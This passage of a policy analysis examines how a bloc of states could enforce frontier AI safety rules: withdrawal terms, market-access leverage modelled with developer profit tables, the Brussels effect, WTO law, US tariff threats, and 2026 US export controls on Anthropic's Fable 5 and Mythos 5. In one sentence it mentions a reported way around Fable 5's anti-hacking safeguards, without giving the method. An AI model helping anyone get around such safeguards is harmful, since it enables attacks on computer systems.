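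Under the general law of treaties, a state may leave an agreement that has no exit clause if the parties intended to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it. It can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms their remaining duties. One likely example, according to Finke, is an outside state gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That argument would usually fail in a regional agreement without the United States and China, because the members knew from the start that outsiders were ahead.

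Finke recommends a five-year agreement, which the parties could extend by two years. Members could withdraw for extraordinary events on four months' notice. This is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond to an outsider that was catching up. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

These figures are for a different kind of agreement, in which the NATO countries and China limit the computing power used for training. Common rules on testing and reporting would not hold members back in the same way, so a bloc can accept a longer notice period. Twelve months would give developers time to get their models approved elsewhere and regulators time to finish open cases. But governments that feel trapped may break the rules instead of leaving, and others may never join. Finke also warns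 that an expiry date encourages companies to wait out the restrictions and lobby against renewal. A bloc could reduce this risk by making renewal automatic unless a majority of members objects.

The rules should also state what happens to the remaining members when one leaves. Japan's notice under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, ended the treaty for all its parties in 1936. An AI agreement should continue among the remaining members unless they decide otherwise. An EU government cannot withdraw from the AI Act without leaving the Union, which normally takes effect two years after it gives notice. This makes the Act far harder to abandon than a separate treaty.

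Some governments stop cooperating with an agreement well before they leave it. Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty without withdrawing. It also refused to work with the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee before leaving the underlying convention on 1 November 2026, as UA.News' *Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe Convention against Torture* reports. The committee's president said the withdrawal ended its mandate to monitor Russian places of detention. An AI agreement should therefore let members stop recognising a state's tests as soon as it blocks inspectors, even if it has not given notice of withdrawal. A state that leaves should still have to protect other members' secrets and report incidents involving models approved before its exit.

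## Market access as leverage over developers

A bloc that has agreed on rules and enforces them among its members still has to get foreign developers to accept them. Most frontier developers have their headquarters, staff and largest data centres outside the bloc, so its main leverage is its power to decide whether they can sell to its customers. The strength of that leverage depends on what a developer would lose by giving up those customers.

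### Comply, split or leave

A foreign developer has three choices. It can sell all its customers one model that meets the bloc's rules, make a separate version for the bloc and sell its ordinary version elsewhere, or leave the bloc's market and avoid the rules.

Six quantities determine which choice is the most profitable:

- R, the developer's yearly worldwide revenue without the rules;
- m, its margin, the share of each euro of sales left after the cost of serving the customer;
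- s, the bloc's share of revenue;
- C, the yearly cost of compliance, such as tests, staff and reports;
- d, the share of a year's sales lost because the rules delay the launch;
- V, the yearly cost of maintaining a separate version.

| Choice | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | mR(1 − d) − C |
| Separate version | mR(1 − sd) − C − V |
| Leave | mR(1 − s) |

If the developer complies everywhere, the delay reduces its sales worldwide. If it makes a separate version for the bloc, it loses sales only there but pays for two products. If it leaves the bloc, it avoids these costs but gives up all its sales there.

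A hypothetical developer with revenue of €10 billion and a margin of 40 percent would earn €4 billion a year without the rules. Compliance costs €100 million, a separate version costs €120 million, and the delay loses it 5 percent of a year's sales, about two and a half weeks' worth. The table gives its profit in millions of euros for three sizes of bloc.

| Bloc's share of revenue | Comply everywhere | Separate version | Leave | Best choice |
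|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3,700 | 3,770 | 3,800 | Leave |
| 25 percent | 3,700 | 3,730 | 3,000 | Separate version |
| 50 percent | 3,700 | 3,680 | 2,000 | Comply everywhere |

The developer leaves the smallest bloc because the €200 million it earns there does not cover the cost of staying. Once the bloc's share passes about 6 percent, making a separate version is the most profitable option. Above 40 percent, selling the compliant model everywhere is more profitable, because a second version would cost €120 million, more than the value of the sales it would save outside the bloc. A bloc can therefore be large enough to keep developers in its market but too small to change what they sell elsewhere.

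The content of the rules matters as much as the size of the bloc. If a review took eight weeks and the developer could sell nothing in that time, it would lose about 15 percent of a year's sales. It would then comply everywhere only if the bloc's share exceeded 80 percent. Long delays hardly affect the decision to stay in the bloc's market, but they make a separate version for the bloc much more attractive.

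The margin in the formula is the profit on each additional sale, not the company's overall profit. A developer whose training costs exceed its earnings can still make money on every customer it serves, and would lose that money by leaving the market. The formula overstates the loss if the developer has too few chips to meet demand, because it could use the freed capacity to serve customers elsewhere. It understates the loss if a rival takes over the abandoned customers and uses the income to catch up.

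### The Brussels effect

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The effect is de facto when companies voluntarily apply the rules to products they sell elsewhere, and de jure when other governments copy the rules. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) examined the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act and concluded that both effects were likely for parts of it. They expected a de facto effect for some general-purpose models, depending partly on whether legislators extended the Act to cover such models, which legislators later did.

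Data protection law offers a precedent. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58 percent of popular websites gave American users two rights from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the right to have their data erased and the right to take it to another service. The rest did not offer both, so even in a favourable case many companies treated Europeans differently.

Bradford argues that the Brussels effect requires a large market, the capacity to write and enforce good rules, strict rules, customers who cannot easily escape them, and a product that is expensive to split into two versions. Siegmann and Anderljung add that the industry should be international, and preferably concentrated in a few companies. EU rules for chemicals spread abroad because chemical companies sell worldwide, while rules for the metal industry, which is mostly regional, did not. Frontier AI resembles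 chemicals in this respect because a handful of developers sell almost everywhere.

The size of the EU's share is less certain. Siegmann and Anderljung put it at at least 15 percent of the world AI market, based on estimates of 15 percent (the EU's share of world output), 20 percent (Europe's share of AI spending in 2021) and 22 percent (the EU's share of the software market). More recent figures are patchy. OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU for the six months to September 2025, shortly before it announced 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT worldwide. The two numbers measure different things, but they suggest a share in the same range. Alphabet earned 29 percent of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, mostly from advertising. With a share of 15 to 25 percent, the EU would be big enough to keep the hypothetical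 developer in its market but not to make it follow EU rules worldwide.

The EU's rules are stricter than those of other jurisdictions, but the gap has narrowed since 2022. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, so a company that does both worldwide may be responding to California law as much as to EU law. The EU goes further on outside evaluators, detailed reports to the regulator and the regulator's own access to models, so a distinct European influence would be easier to identify in these areas.

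The Commission has strong legal powers but a small staff. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that without enforcement, companies could ignore the rules even inside the EU, so there would be no compliance to spread beyond it.

Most customers in the EU cannot avoid its rules. A hospital in Lyon has to operate there, and any rival frontier model it switched to would have to meet the same requirements. A multinational bank could run only some of its work through an office outside the bloc. Customers outside the EU have more choice. They are unlikely to notice additional testing, but they may switch to another product if compliance makes a model slower or more likely to refuse requests.

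The cost of making a separate version of a frontier model for one market depends on what that market's rules require. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for changes made near the start of production, such as collecting different training data. These are expensive to make for a single market. Changes at the end of production are cheap, as when Tesla limited its driver-assistance functions in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

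| Duty | Cost of complying only for the bloc | Likely spread beyond the bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model's parameters from theft | Very high, since the same parameters usually serve all customers | Strong |
| Remove dangerous material from the training data | High, as it needs a second training run | Strong |
| Test the model for dangerous abilities | High, because the findings apply to the model wherever it is sold | Strong for the testing, weaker for acting on the results |
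| Filter dangerous answers | Low | Weak, unless the developer wants the filter anyway |
| Wait for a review before release | Almost nothing | Weak |

The EU is more likely to raise security and testing standards worldwide than to delay a model's release outside the EU, so an EU waiting period would seldom keep a model from attackers abroad.

### What developers have done so far

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI signed the Code of Practice in 2025, which suggests that companies may not carry out threats they make while legislators are still negotiating.

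The Code had 26 signatories when the European Commission published its first list, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the Commission listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an over-reach, as Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code* reports. Meta rejected the whole Code as too restrictive, according to TechInformed. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was on the September 2026 list.

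The signatures show that most leading Western developers chose to comply in a recognised way rather than enter a dispute with the regulator. Signing gives companies legal certainty that they would otherwise lack, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But a signature does not show whether a developer applies the same safeguards outside Europe, as a Brussels effect would require. Refusing to sign also does not mean leaving the EU market. Meta, which refused, must still meet the Act's requirements for any covered model it offers there.

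Developers have more often delayed products in Europe than abandoned the market. In the four cases below, the companies' explanations are not always complete.

| Product | What happened | Company's explanation | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Opened in the US in March 2023 and in the EU in July | Google wanted to consult regulators first | Ireland's data protection authority said in June that it had not received the privacy assessment it needed |
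| Meta's Llama models that process images | From September 2024, the licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU | "Unpredictable" European regulation | No authority had announced a ban |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in the US in October 2024 and in the EU at the end of March 2025 | Duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act to open its systems to competitors | The EU launch coincided with the first support for French, German, Italian and Spanish |
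| OpenAI's video generator Sora | Opened in the US in December 2024 and in the EU in February 2025 | OpenAI named no specific law | The United Kingdom, outside the EU, had to wait as well |

Bard's is the only case in which a regulator confirmed that the law delayed the launch. Apple may have been waiting for language support, and Meta may have wanted to pressure legislators, although the reasons both companies gave could also be true. All four cases began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models started to apply in August 2025, and the companies complained mostly about data protection and competition law, so the cases cannot show how those duties affect launches. They do show that a developer can easily choose a different release date for Europe.

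In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users worldwide in response to American export controls aimed at foreign nationals, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). A developer can usually tell from an internet address which country a customer is in, but not the customer's nationality, which may be why Anthropic did not serve Americans separately. European market rules instead divide customers by location, which is easier for developers than dividing them by most other criteria.

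### Pooling the markets of middle powers

If market size decides how a developer responds, smaller states can gain leverage by acting together. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed this in an October 2026 Project Syndicate commentary, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want "middle powers" such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets conditional on common safety requirements, including compulsory testing before release and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents, and prepare a common position for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

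Shares of world output give a rough idea of what pooling could add. The EU accounts for about 18 percent of world output, according to International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025. Adding the five other countries would bring the total to about 29 percent, and adding the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia would bring it to about 36 percent. Shares of AI revenue may differ a lot, since American companies spend heavily on AI and many Indian users pay little or nothing. Even at 36 percent, the hypothetical developer would still make a separate version for the pool, though it would be close to choosing to comply everywhere instead.

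The proposal would help the smaller members most. South Korea accounts for less than 2 percent of world output, so the hypothetical developer would sooner leave than meet costly Korean rules. Inside the pool, South Korea could ask for the same tests as the EU does. This benefit depends on every member accepting a single evaluation. South Africa, with about 0.4 percent of world output, would bring the developer about €16 million a year in profit, less than the €20 million cost of a separate South African test.

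Members would also have to refuse a non-compliant model together. Each government has a reason to admit the model anyway, because its companies would get it while competitors in other member states waited. Each defection reduces the developer's loss from ignoring the rules and makes further defections more tempting. A joint declaration could not prevent this, so the agreement would have to require each member to keep a refused model off its market and give the other members a way to penalize any that did not.

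A more basic objection is that these countries need the models more than developers need any one country as a customer. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* reports that the United States and China host around 90 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity and released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from everyone else. It advises middle powers to make guaranteed access to frontier models their first priority, which is hard to reconcile with threatening to refuse them. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that safety advocates in these countries should turn from global governance to national interests. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting in Ottawa where a policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development,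 and saw this as a reason to build a coalition.

A bloc's threat to a developer is more believable if the bloc has an alternative to that developer's models. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that middle powers could answer American restrictions by turning to open-weight models. They could use the same threat against a developer that refused their rules. It would work for ordinary office tasks, where a slightly weaker model is often good enough, but less well for defending networks against attackers who have the best model. Many capable open-weight models also come from Chinese developers, who seldom publish safety tests, so the bloc might replace a well-tested product with a poorly tested one. Competition between suppliers helps more, because a developer has much more to lose by leaving if it expects a competitor to accept the bloc's terms. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be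 a US-China duopoly* argues that American and Chinese rivalry for markets could give countries such as India some leverage.

### What market access cannot reach

A company can use a model internally to write software or design its next model without selling anything in the bloc, so it has no customers for that model to lose. The bloc could instead attach conditions to the company, allowing it to sell its public model only if it also applied agreed safeguards to unreleased ones. At a share of 25 percent, the hypothetical developer earns €730 million a year more by staying with a separate version than by leaving, so it would accept up to that much in additional costs. It would refuse if the safeguards slowed internal research that it valued more than that. The bloc would also still have difficulty inspecting a foreign laboratory.

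Market access gives a bloc even less leverage over state AI systems. A military laboratory in the United States or China sells nothing in the bloc, and most agreements would exempt national defence anyway. The bloc has some influence over the companies that supply such laboratories, but only through their civilian products.

Market access gives a bloc less leverage over developers of open-weight models. A company that gives its model away may earn nothing directly from users in the bloc, so it loses little if the bloc forbids the release. Once the files are online, anyone in the bloc can also copy them from a foreign website. Meta's licence for the Llama models excludes Europeans, but that does not physically stop them from downloading the parameters. A ban would therefore be effective mainly against the bloc's own businesses.

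### Whether strict rules move development elsewhere

Market access rules apply to developers based on where they sell a model, not where they train it. A company that moved its laboratory from Paris to Boston would have the same duties towards European customers as before, so the move would not reduce its compliance costs unless it also left the European market. This is the usual reply to a common argument that strict regulation only drives developers to countries with looser rules.

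The reply holds only for duties that depend on sale. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that research would probably leave the EU if EU rules applied to research and development even without a product on the market. The AI Act would create a similar incentive under the disputed reading that it covers a developer's "own use in the Union". Duties that depend on harm inside the bloc are harder to avoid by relocating. Under such a duty, a developer whose model broke into a Belgian hospital's network during testing would be answerable whether its engineers worked in Brussels or Seattle.

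A developer inside the bloc is also easier to inspect and fine than a foreign one, and it usually has more to lose. A European start-up with 70 percent of its sales in the EU would lose most of its business by leaving the market, while an American competitor with 20 percent can at least consider it. This could make founders reluctant to begin in Europe, but the effect is hard to measure because founders also consider investors, electricity, chips and staff. The United States and China already led in new models in 2024, before the duties on general-purpose models applied, so those duties cannot be the main cause of that lead, although expectations of stricter rules may have contributed. Evidence from data protection law is also inconclusive. Siegmann and Anderljung cite interviews with German start-ups that could not establish whether the General Data Protection Regulation had helped or hindered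 innovation, and other research that found it favoured large companies.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Act would seldom lead businesses using AI to move existing operations, because moving is so expensive, but was more likely to influence where they put new ones. The same probably applies to developers. A company with a laboratory in Paris will not close it over a few extra tests, but it may build its next one in London or Toronto if it expects European officials to interfere with research. Researchers studying relocation should therefore examine where developers open new laboratories, because counting closures would miss most of it.

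## How states outside the agreement may respond

Foreign developers decide whether to accept a bloc's rules largely by weighing compliance costs against sales in the bloc. Their home governments can join the agreement, challenge its rules under trade law, or retaliate against its members. The United States matters most because it hosts most of the leading developers and has already threatened several countries over their digital rules.

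### Joining, and what makes membership pay

States that reduce a shared danger face free-riding, because a state that stays out gets most of the benefit without contributing. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus studied this problem for climate change. In his simplest model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. If there were ten equal countries, each would charge a tenth of the price that would be best for the group. Voluntary treaties help very little in this model because only groups of two or three countries are stable. In a larger group, each member does better by leaving while the others continue.

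Nordhaus's solution is a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The table gives his estimates for the United States, in billions of dollars a year, when the other high-income countries have joined and the minimum price is $25 a ton.

| Tariff on outsiders | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
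| 4 percent | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

He then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joined. At $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 percent was enough to get every region to join. At $50, a 5 percent tariff achieved over 90 percent of the possible gains, but at $100 the club mostly failed, even with fairly high tariffs. The cost of membership rises steeply with the carbon price while the penalty for staying out does not, and many countries therefore prefer to pay the penalty. A bloc with strict AI rules would likewise have to offer more to attract members than one with mild rules.

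Nordhaus's figures depend heavily on the tariff, which an AI bloc probably could not use. A general tariff on states that refuse to join would break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, and Nordhaus assumes that governments first amend those rules and that outsiders don't retaliate. His tariff also benefits the members that charge it, whereas a bloc that refuses a non-compliant AI model deprives its own companies of a useful product.

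The bloc would therefore have to rely on benefits that it can reserve for members.

| Benefit | Can the bloc reserve it? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed test results | Yes | Users everywhere need to know about the main dangers |
| Recognition of a state's own tests throughout the bloc | Partly | For services, WTO rules require the bloc to give outsiders a chance to join or to prove that their tests are equivalent |
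| Incident alerts | Yes, but at a risk to members | Attackers can reach the bloc through the networks of an outsider that received no warning |
| Access to frontier models | Only if members host the developers or negotiate access | Most of the developers are American or Chinese |
| A vote on future rules | Yes | Worth most to states with developers of their own |
| Safer models | No | Developers usually sell the same model elsewhere |

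Members cannot keep the safety benefits of an agreement to themselves, because a developer that removes a dangerous ability from a model to satisfy the bloc normally removes it for everyone. Suppose joining would cost a state €200 million a year and its participation would add safety worth €50 million to its citizens. It would stay out, since it gets the safety that other members produce anyway. If members also received shared laboratories, test results and recognition that were worth €170 million to the state and unavailable to outsiders, it would gain €20 million by joining.

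Climate change also differs from AI in how much one outsider matters. Each country's emissions add to a total, whereas a single model from one country could cause much of the harm the agreement is meant to prevent. Nordhaus leaves catastrophic thresholds out of his model and notes that they would raise different problems. A state with a frontier laboratory may contribute more to an AI bloc's safety than ten states without developers, but it would also give up the most by joining.

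### Challenging the rules under trade law

An outside government that objects to a bloc's rules can complain to the WTO. For example, it might challenge a rule that, before selling a model, every frontier developer must give official testers access to it with its safeguards switched off. The legal test depends partly on whether the model is a good or a service.

A model inside a phone or robot is part of a good, but most frontier models reach customers over the internet, which makes them look more like computer services. The status of a downloaded file of parameters is unsettled because governments have never agreed how to classify digital products delivered without a disc or other physical carrier.

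The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers goods, forbids technical rules that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. A government challenging the bloc's rules would have to identify a less restrictive measure that protects people equally well. Letting developers test their own models would restrict trade less, but the bloc could answer that outsiders have found faults that developers missed. The challenger would have a stronger case if the bloc had refused to accept an equally good test by a foreign institute. A clause recognizing such tests would help the bloc defend its rules and save developers money. Following an international standard would also help the bloc, because a rule that does so is presumed under the WTO agreement not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

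The rules on services are looser and depend on what each state has promised for each sector. Where a state has promised equal treatment, it must not favour its own suppliers, even indirectly. The United States might complain that a compute threshold affects mostly American companies. The bloc would have a good defence if the threshold was based on risk and applied to its own developers too, but an exemption for a favoured local company would badly weaken it. In a case that Antigua brought over online gambling, the WTO's judges accepted in 2005 that the United States could restrict remote betting to protect public morals. The United States still lost, partly because its law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

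A bloc could also invoke the security exceptions. These let a government take action it "considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in certain situations, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that judges may check whether such a situation exists. The United States rejects that view. A permanent testing law that applies to friendly countries in peacetime fits these exceptions poorly, so the bloc would do better to rely on the general exceptions for public order and for human life and health.

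Digital trade agreements add a more specific obstacle. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding a program's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of sale. Regulators may still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The United States and Japan have a similar agreement. The EU has accepted comparable clauses with Japan and the United Kingdom, and the British one makes an exception for regulators that protect the public's safety online. The United States could invoke these clauses against Canada or Japan, but not against the EU, with which it has no such agreement.

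These clauses affect each kind of model access differently. Testers who question a model through an interface see its answers but not its code, so the ban does not apply, even if the developer has switched off the safeguards. The model's parameters are harder to classify. They are numbers produced by training rather than code written by programmers, but a developer could argue that they express an algorithm. If the European Commission demanded code under its 2026 implementing regulation, the demand would be for a particular evaluation, which the exceptions for regulators usually allow. A rule requiring every developer to hand over its code before every sale would be much easier to challenge. A bloc should therefore begin with access through an interface and demand code or parameters only in individual cases, with stated reasons.

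Cases at the WTO take years, and its appeal court has lacked judges since 2019, so a losing government can file an appeal that cannot be heard. A government that wants quick results has more reason to pressure the bloc directly.

### Tariffs and other retaliation

In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or regulations burdened American companies. More specific threats followed.

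| Date | Foreign measure | American response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Canada's digital services tax | Trump broke off trade talks | Canada cancelled the tax two days later |
| August 2025 | Digital taxes and rules on online services and markets in general | Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports | The EU kept its digital laws |
| September 2025 | EU fine of €2.95 billion on Google | Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs | The Commission maintained the fine |
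| December 2025 | EU digital rules and fines | The US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named nine, including the AI developer Mistral | The EU defended its right to regulate |
| December 2025 | EU rules on online content | The State Department barred former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four others from entering the United States | The Commission condemned the bans |

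In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. This made sudden tariff threats harder to carry out, but the president has other powers, including Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs after an investigation into unfair foreign practices. After the ruling, the US Trade Representative said he expected new investigations to cover discrimination against American technology companies.

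Canada may have given way faster than the EU because it had more to lose. About three-quarters of its goods exports go to the United States, compared with about a fifth of the EU's exports outside the Union. Canada was also giving up a tax, which is easier to cancel than a body of law covering 27 countries. American threats did not delay the EU's duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them, though they may have made officials more cautious in ways outsiders cannot observe.

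An outside state could put pressure on a bloc of middle powers through its weakest member. If the United States threatened tariffs only on South Korea, the other members' exports would be unaffected, and they might leave South Korea to decide alone how to respond. The agreement could commit all members to respond together, for example by sharing the cost of the tariffs or imposing joint countermeasures. The EU already has such a law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023, which lets it restrict trade, investment and access to public contracts when a foreign government uses economic pressure to change EU policy.

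The United States can also try to stop countries from joining. In a trade agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised to consult the United States before making any digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardise essential American interests. Similar promises from other governments would give the United States a say in whether they joined an AI bloc.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

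A state outside the agreement can use tariffs to raise the price of a bloc's exports, or export controls to cut off the bloc's access to a model altogether. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own employees.

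The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the American export controls on these models as the first known to target a particular frontier model. Anthropic confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

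Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The company had seen a demonstration that revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, nobody could release a new frontier model. The order contained no details of the security concern, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had stronger evidence.

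The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 27 June Anthropic announced that some American operators of critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5 again, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access returned on 1 July.

In return, Anthropic made promises about future models as well as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), citing a letter seen by Reuters, lists commitments to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases. MeriTalk adds that Anthropic would provide models for evaluation before release. Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick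 said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In less than three weeks, the American government had obtained a promise of early access to models, which EU law does not give the AI Office.

European leaders objected mainly to losing access. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the case showed why Europe needed more technological independence, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) reports that Commissioner Virkkunen wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk.

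The G7 leaders met in France five days after the order. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports that Emmanuel Macron thought it a "good thing" that American officials saw the dangers of frontier models but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. The leaders discussed common principles for access but did not agree on a joint declaration, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). Macron said that several democracies would begin building a platform for common AI standards in the following months.

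The summit also produced the outline of a rival club. According to The Indian Express, the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed cooperation on model access and chip trade that would exclude China, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. Such a club would offer access to advanced models, which is the benefit a bloc of middle powers finds hardest to provide. Washington could then deny access to partners that impose their own testing rules.

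### How dependence weakens a bloc

A bloc's threat to refuse a model depends heavily on having an alternative. Suppose a developer earns €1 billion a year in profit from the bloc, and its customers there gain €5 billion a year from the model beyond what they pay for it. If they have no alternative, a refusal would cost the bloc five times as much as it would cost the developer, and both sides know this. If a rival model would give them four-fifths of the same benefit, the bloc would lose only €1 billion a year, about as much as the developer.

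A developer's interest in keeping its customers does little to protect them when its government decides whether they keep access. Anthropic wanted to keep selling Fable 5 in June 2026 but had to obey the US government's order. According to The Indian Express, Macron replied that nobody would pay for American models if they feared losing them at any moment. The risk of losing customers gives Washington a reason to use this power sparingly, but customers may not leave as quickly as Macron suggested. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that many European companies still put performance ahead of independence. It cites an EU estimate that the Union relies on foreign providers for over 80 percent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

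European researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond. The Decoder reports that Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models and chips like the one that created the aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build competitors to Mythos or Fable 5. He wanted to secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity, and that the French developer Mistral has "fallen far behind".

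Röttger is probably right about the next few years, but a contract with a developer would not have prevented the June shutdown, because an American company cannot promise to disobey an American order. The bloc would need a promise from the US government, such as a minimum notice period before it cuts off hospitals and power companies. An easier precaution would be to require these users to have a backup, either a model from a different country or an open-weight model on their own computers. Either would keep most ordinary work going and make the bloc harder to threaten.

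### China's alternative

China has its own plan for international AI governance. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Chinese government wanted to base there. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The accompanying action plan gave the United Nations a central role and promised poorer countries help with infrastructure, training and open-source technology. It also called for risk assessment and common safety standards, but created no binding duty to test frontier models before release.

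Since 2023 the Chinese government has objected to exclusive groups that hinder other countries' AI development. It would probably see a bloc of democracies with its own market rules as one of these, particularly if the bloc also restricted chip exports. A country such as Indonesia or Kenya could join both the bloc and a Chinese-led organisation, since common testing rules and Chinese technical help are compatible. But if China offers capable open-weight models and cheap computing without strict conditions, the bloc will have to offer more to attract these countries.

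China's domestic rules are stricter than this offer suggests. China requires companies that provide generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. But these rules mostly concern political content, and they don't give foreign regulators access to the assessment results.

Chinese law could prevent a developer from complying with the bloc's rules. Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The Chinese government could argue that this covers test records or model parameters that a foreign AI regulator demands. Article 26 allows China to answer discriminatory restrictions on data and related technology with equivalent measures. The bloc could let a Chinese developer submit a copy of its model for testing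 at a secure site outside China, but the developer might need an export licence to send it. If the Chinese government refused the licence, the bloc would have to decide whether to ban an untested model whose parameters people in the bloc might already have downloaded.

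## How costs and benefits fall on developers and states

A government that joins a bloc risks foreign pressure, and the rules also cost money. Developers pay for tests and paperwork, customers may wait longer for a new model, and taxpayers usually fund the regulator. People outside the bloc often get safer models without paying for the rules.

### What compliance costs

| Kind of cost | Who pays first | What drives it | Public estimate |
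|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and documents | Developer | Number of models and of separate laws | Rough, and older than the final AI Act |
| Testing | Developer | Depth of access and computing time | Rough |
| Security | Developer | How capable a thief the developer must keep out | Apparently no sound one |
| Delay | Developer and customers | Length of any review | Apparently no sound one |
| Lost sales | Developer and the customers who go without | How often a regulator restricts a model | Apparently no sound one |
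| Public supervision | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Staff and computing | Published budgets, though not always for frontier work alone |

The most direct estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023). It estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, the strictest then under negotiation, as a share of the total investment in a model. For models trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, the share was between 0.07 and 1.34 percent, which would be between €700,000 and €13.4 million on an investment of €1 billion. The lower end is more likely for a model that expensive, because much of the compliance cost is fixed.

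The Future Society describes its assumptions as very conservative, but it was arguing for stricter rules, and it made the estimate before legislators had agreed on the final Act and well before the Code of Practice existed. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher figure, a 2021 estimate that complying with the Act could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's total expense. That estimate dates from the Commission's original proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models, so it is of little use for judging the cost of the frontier duties.

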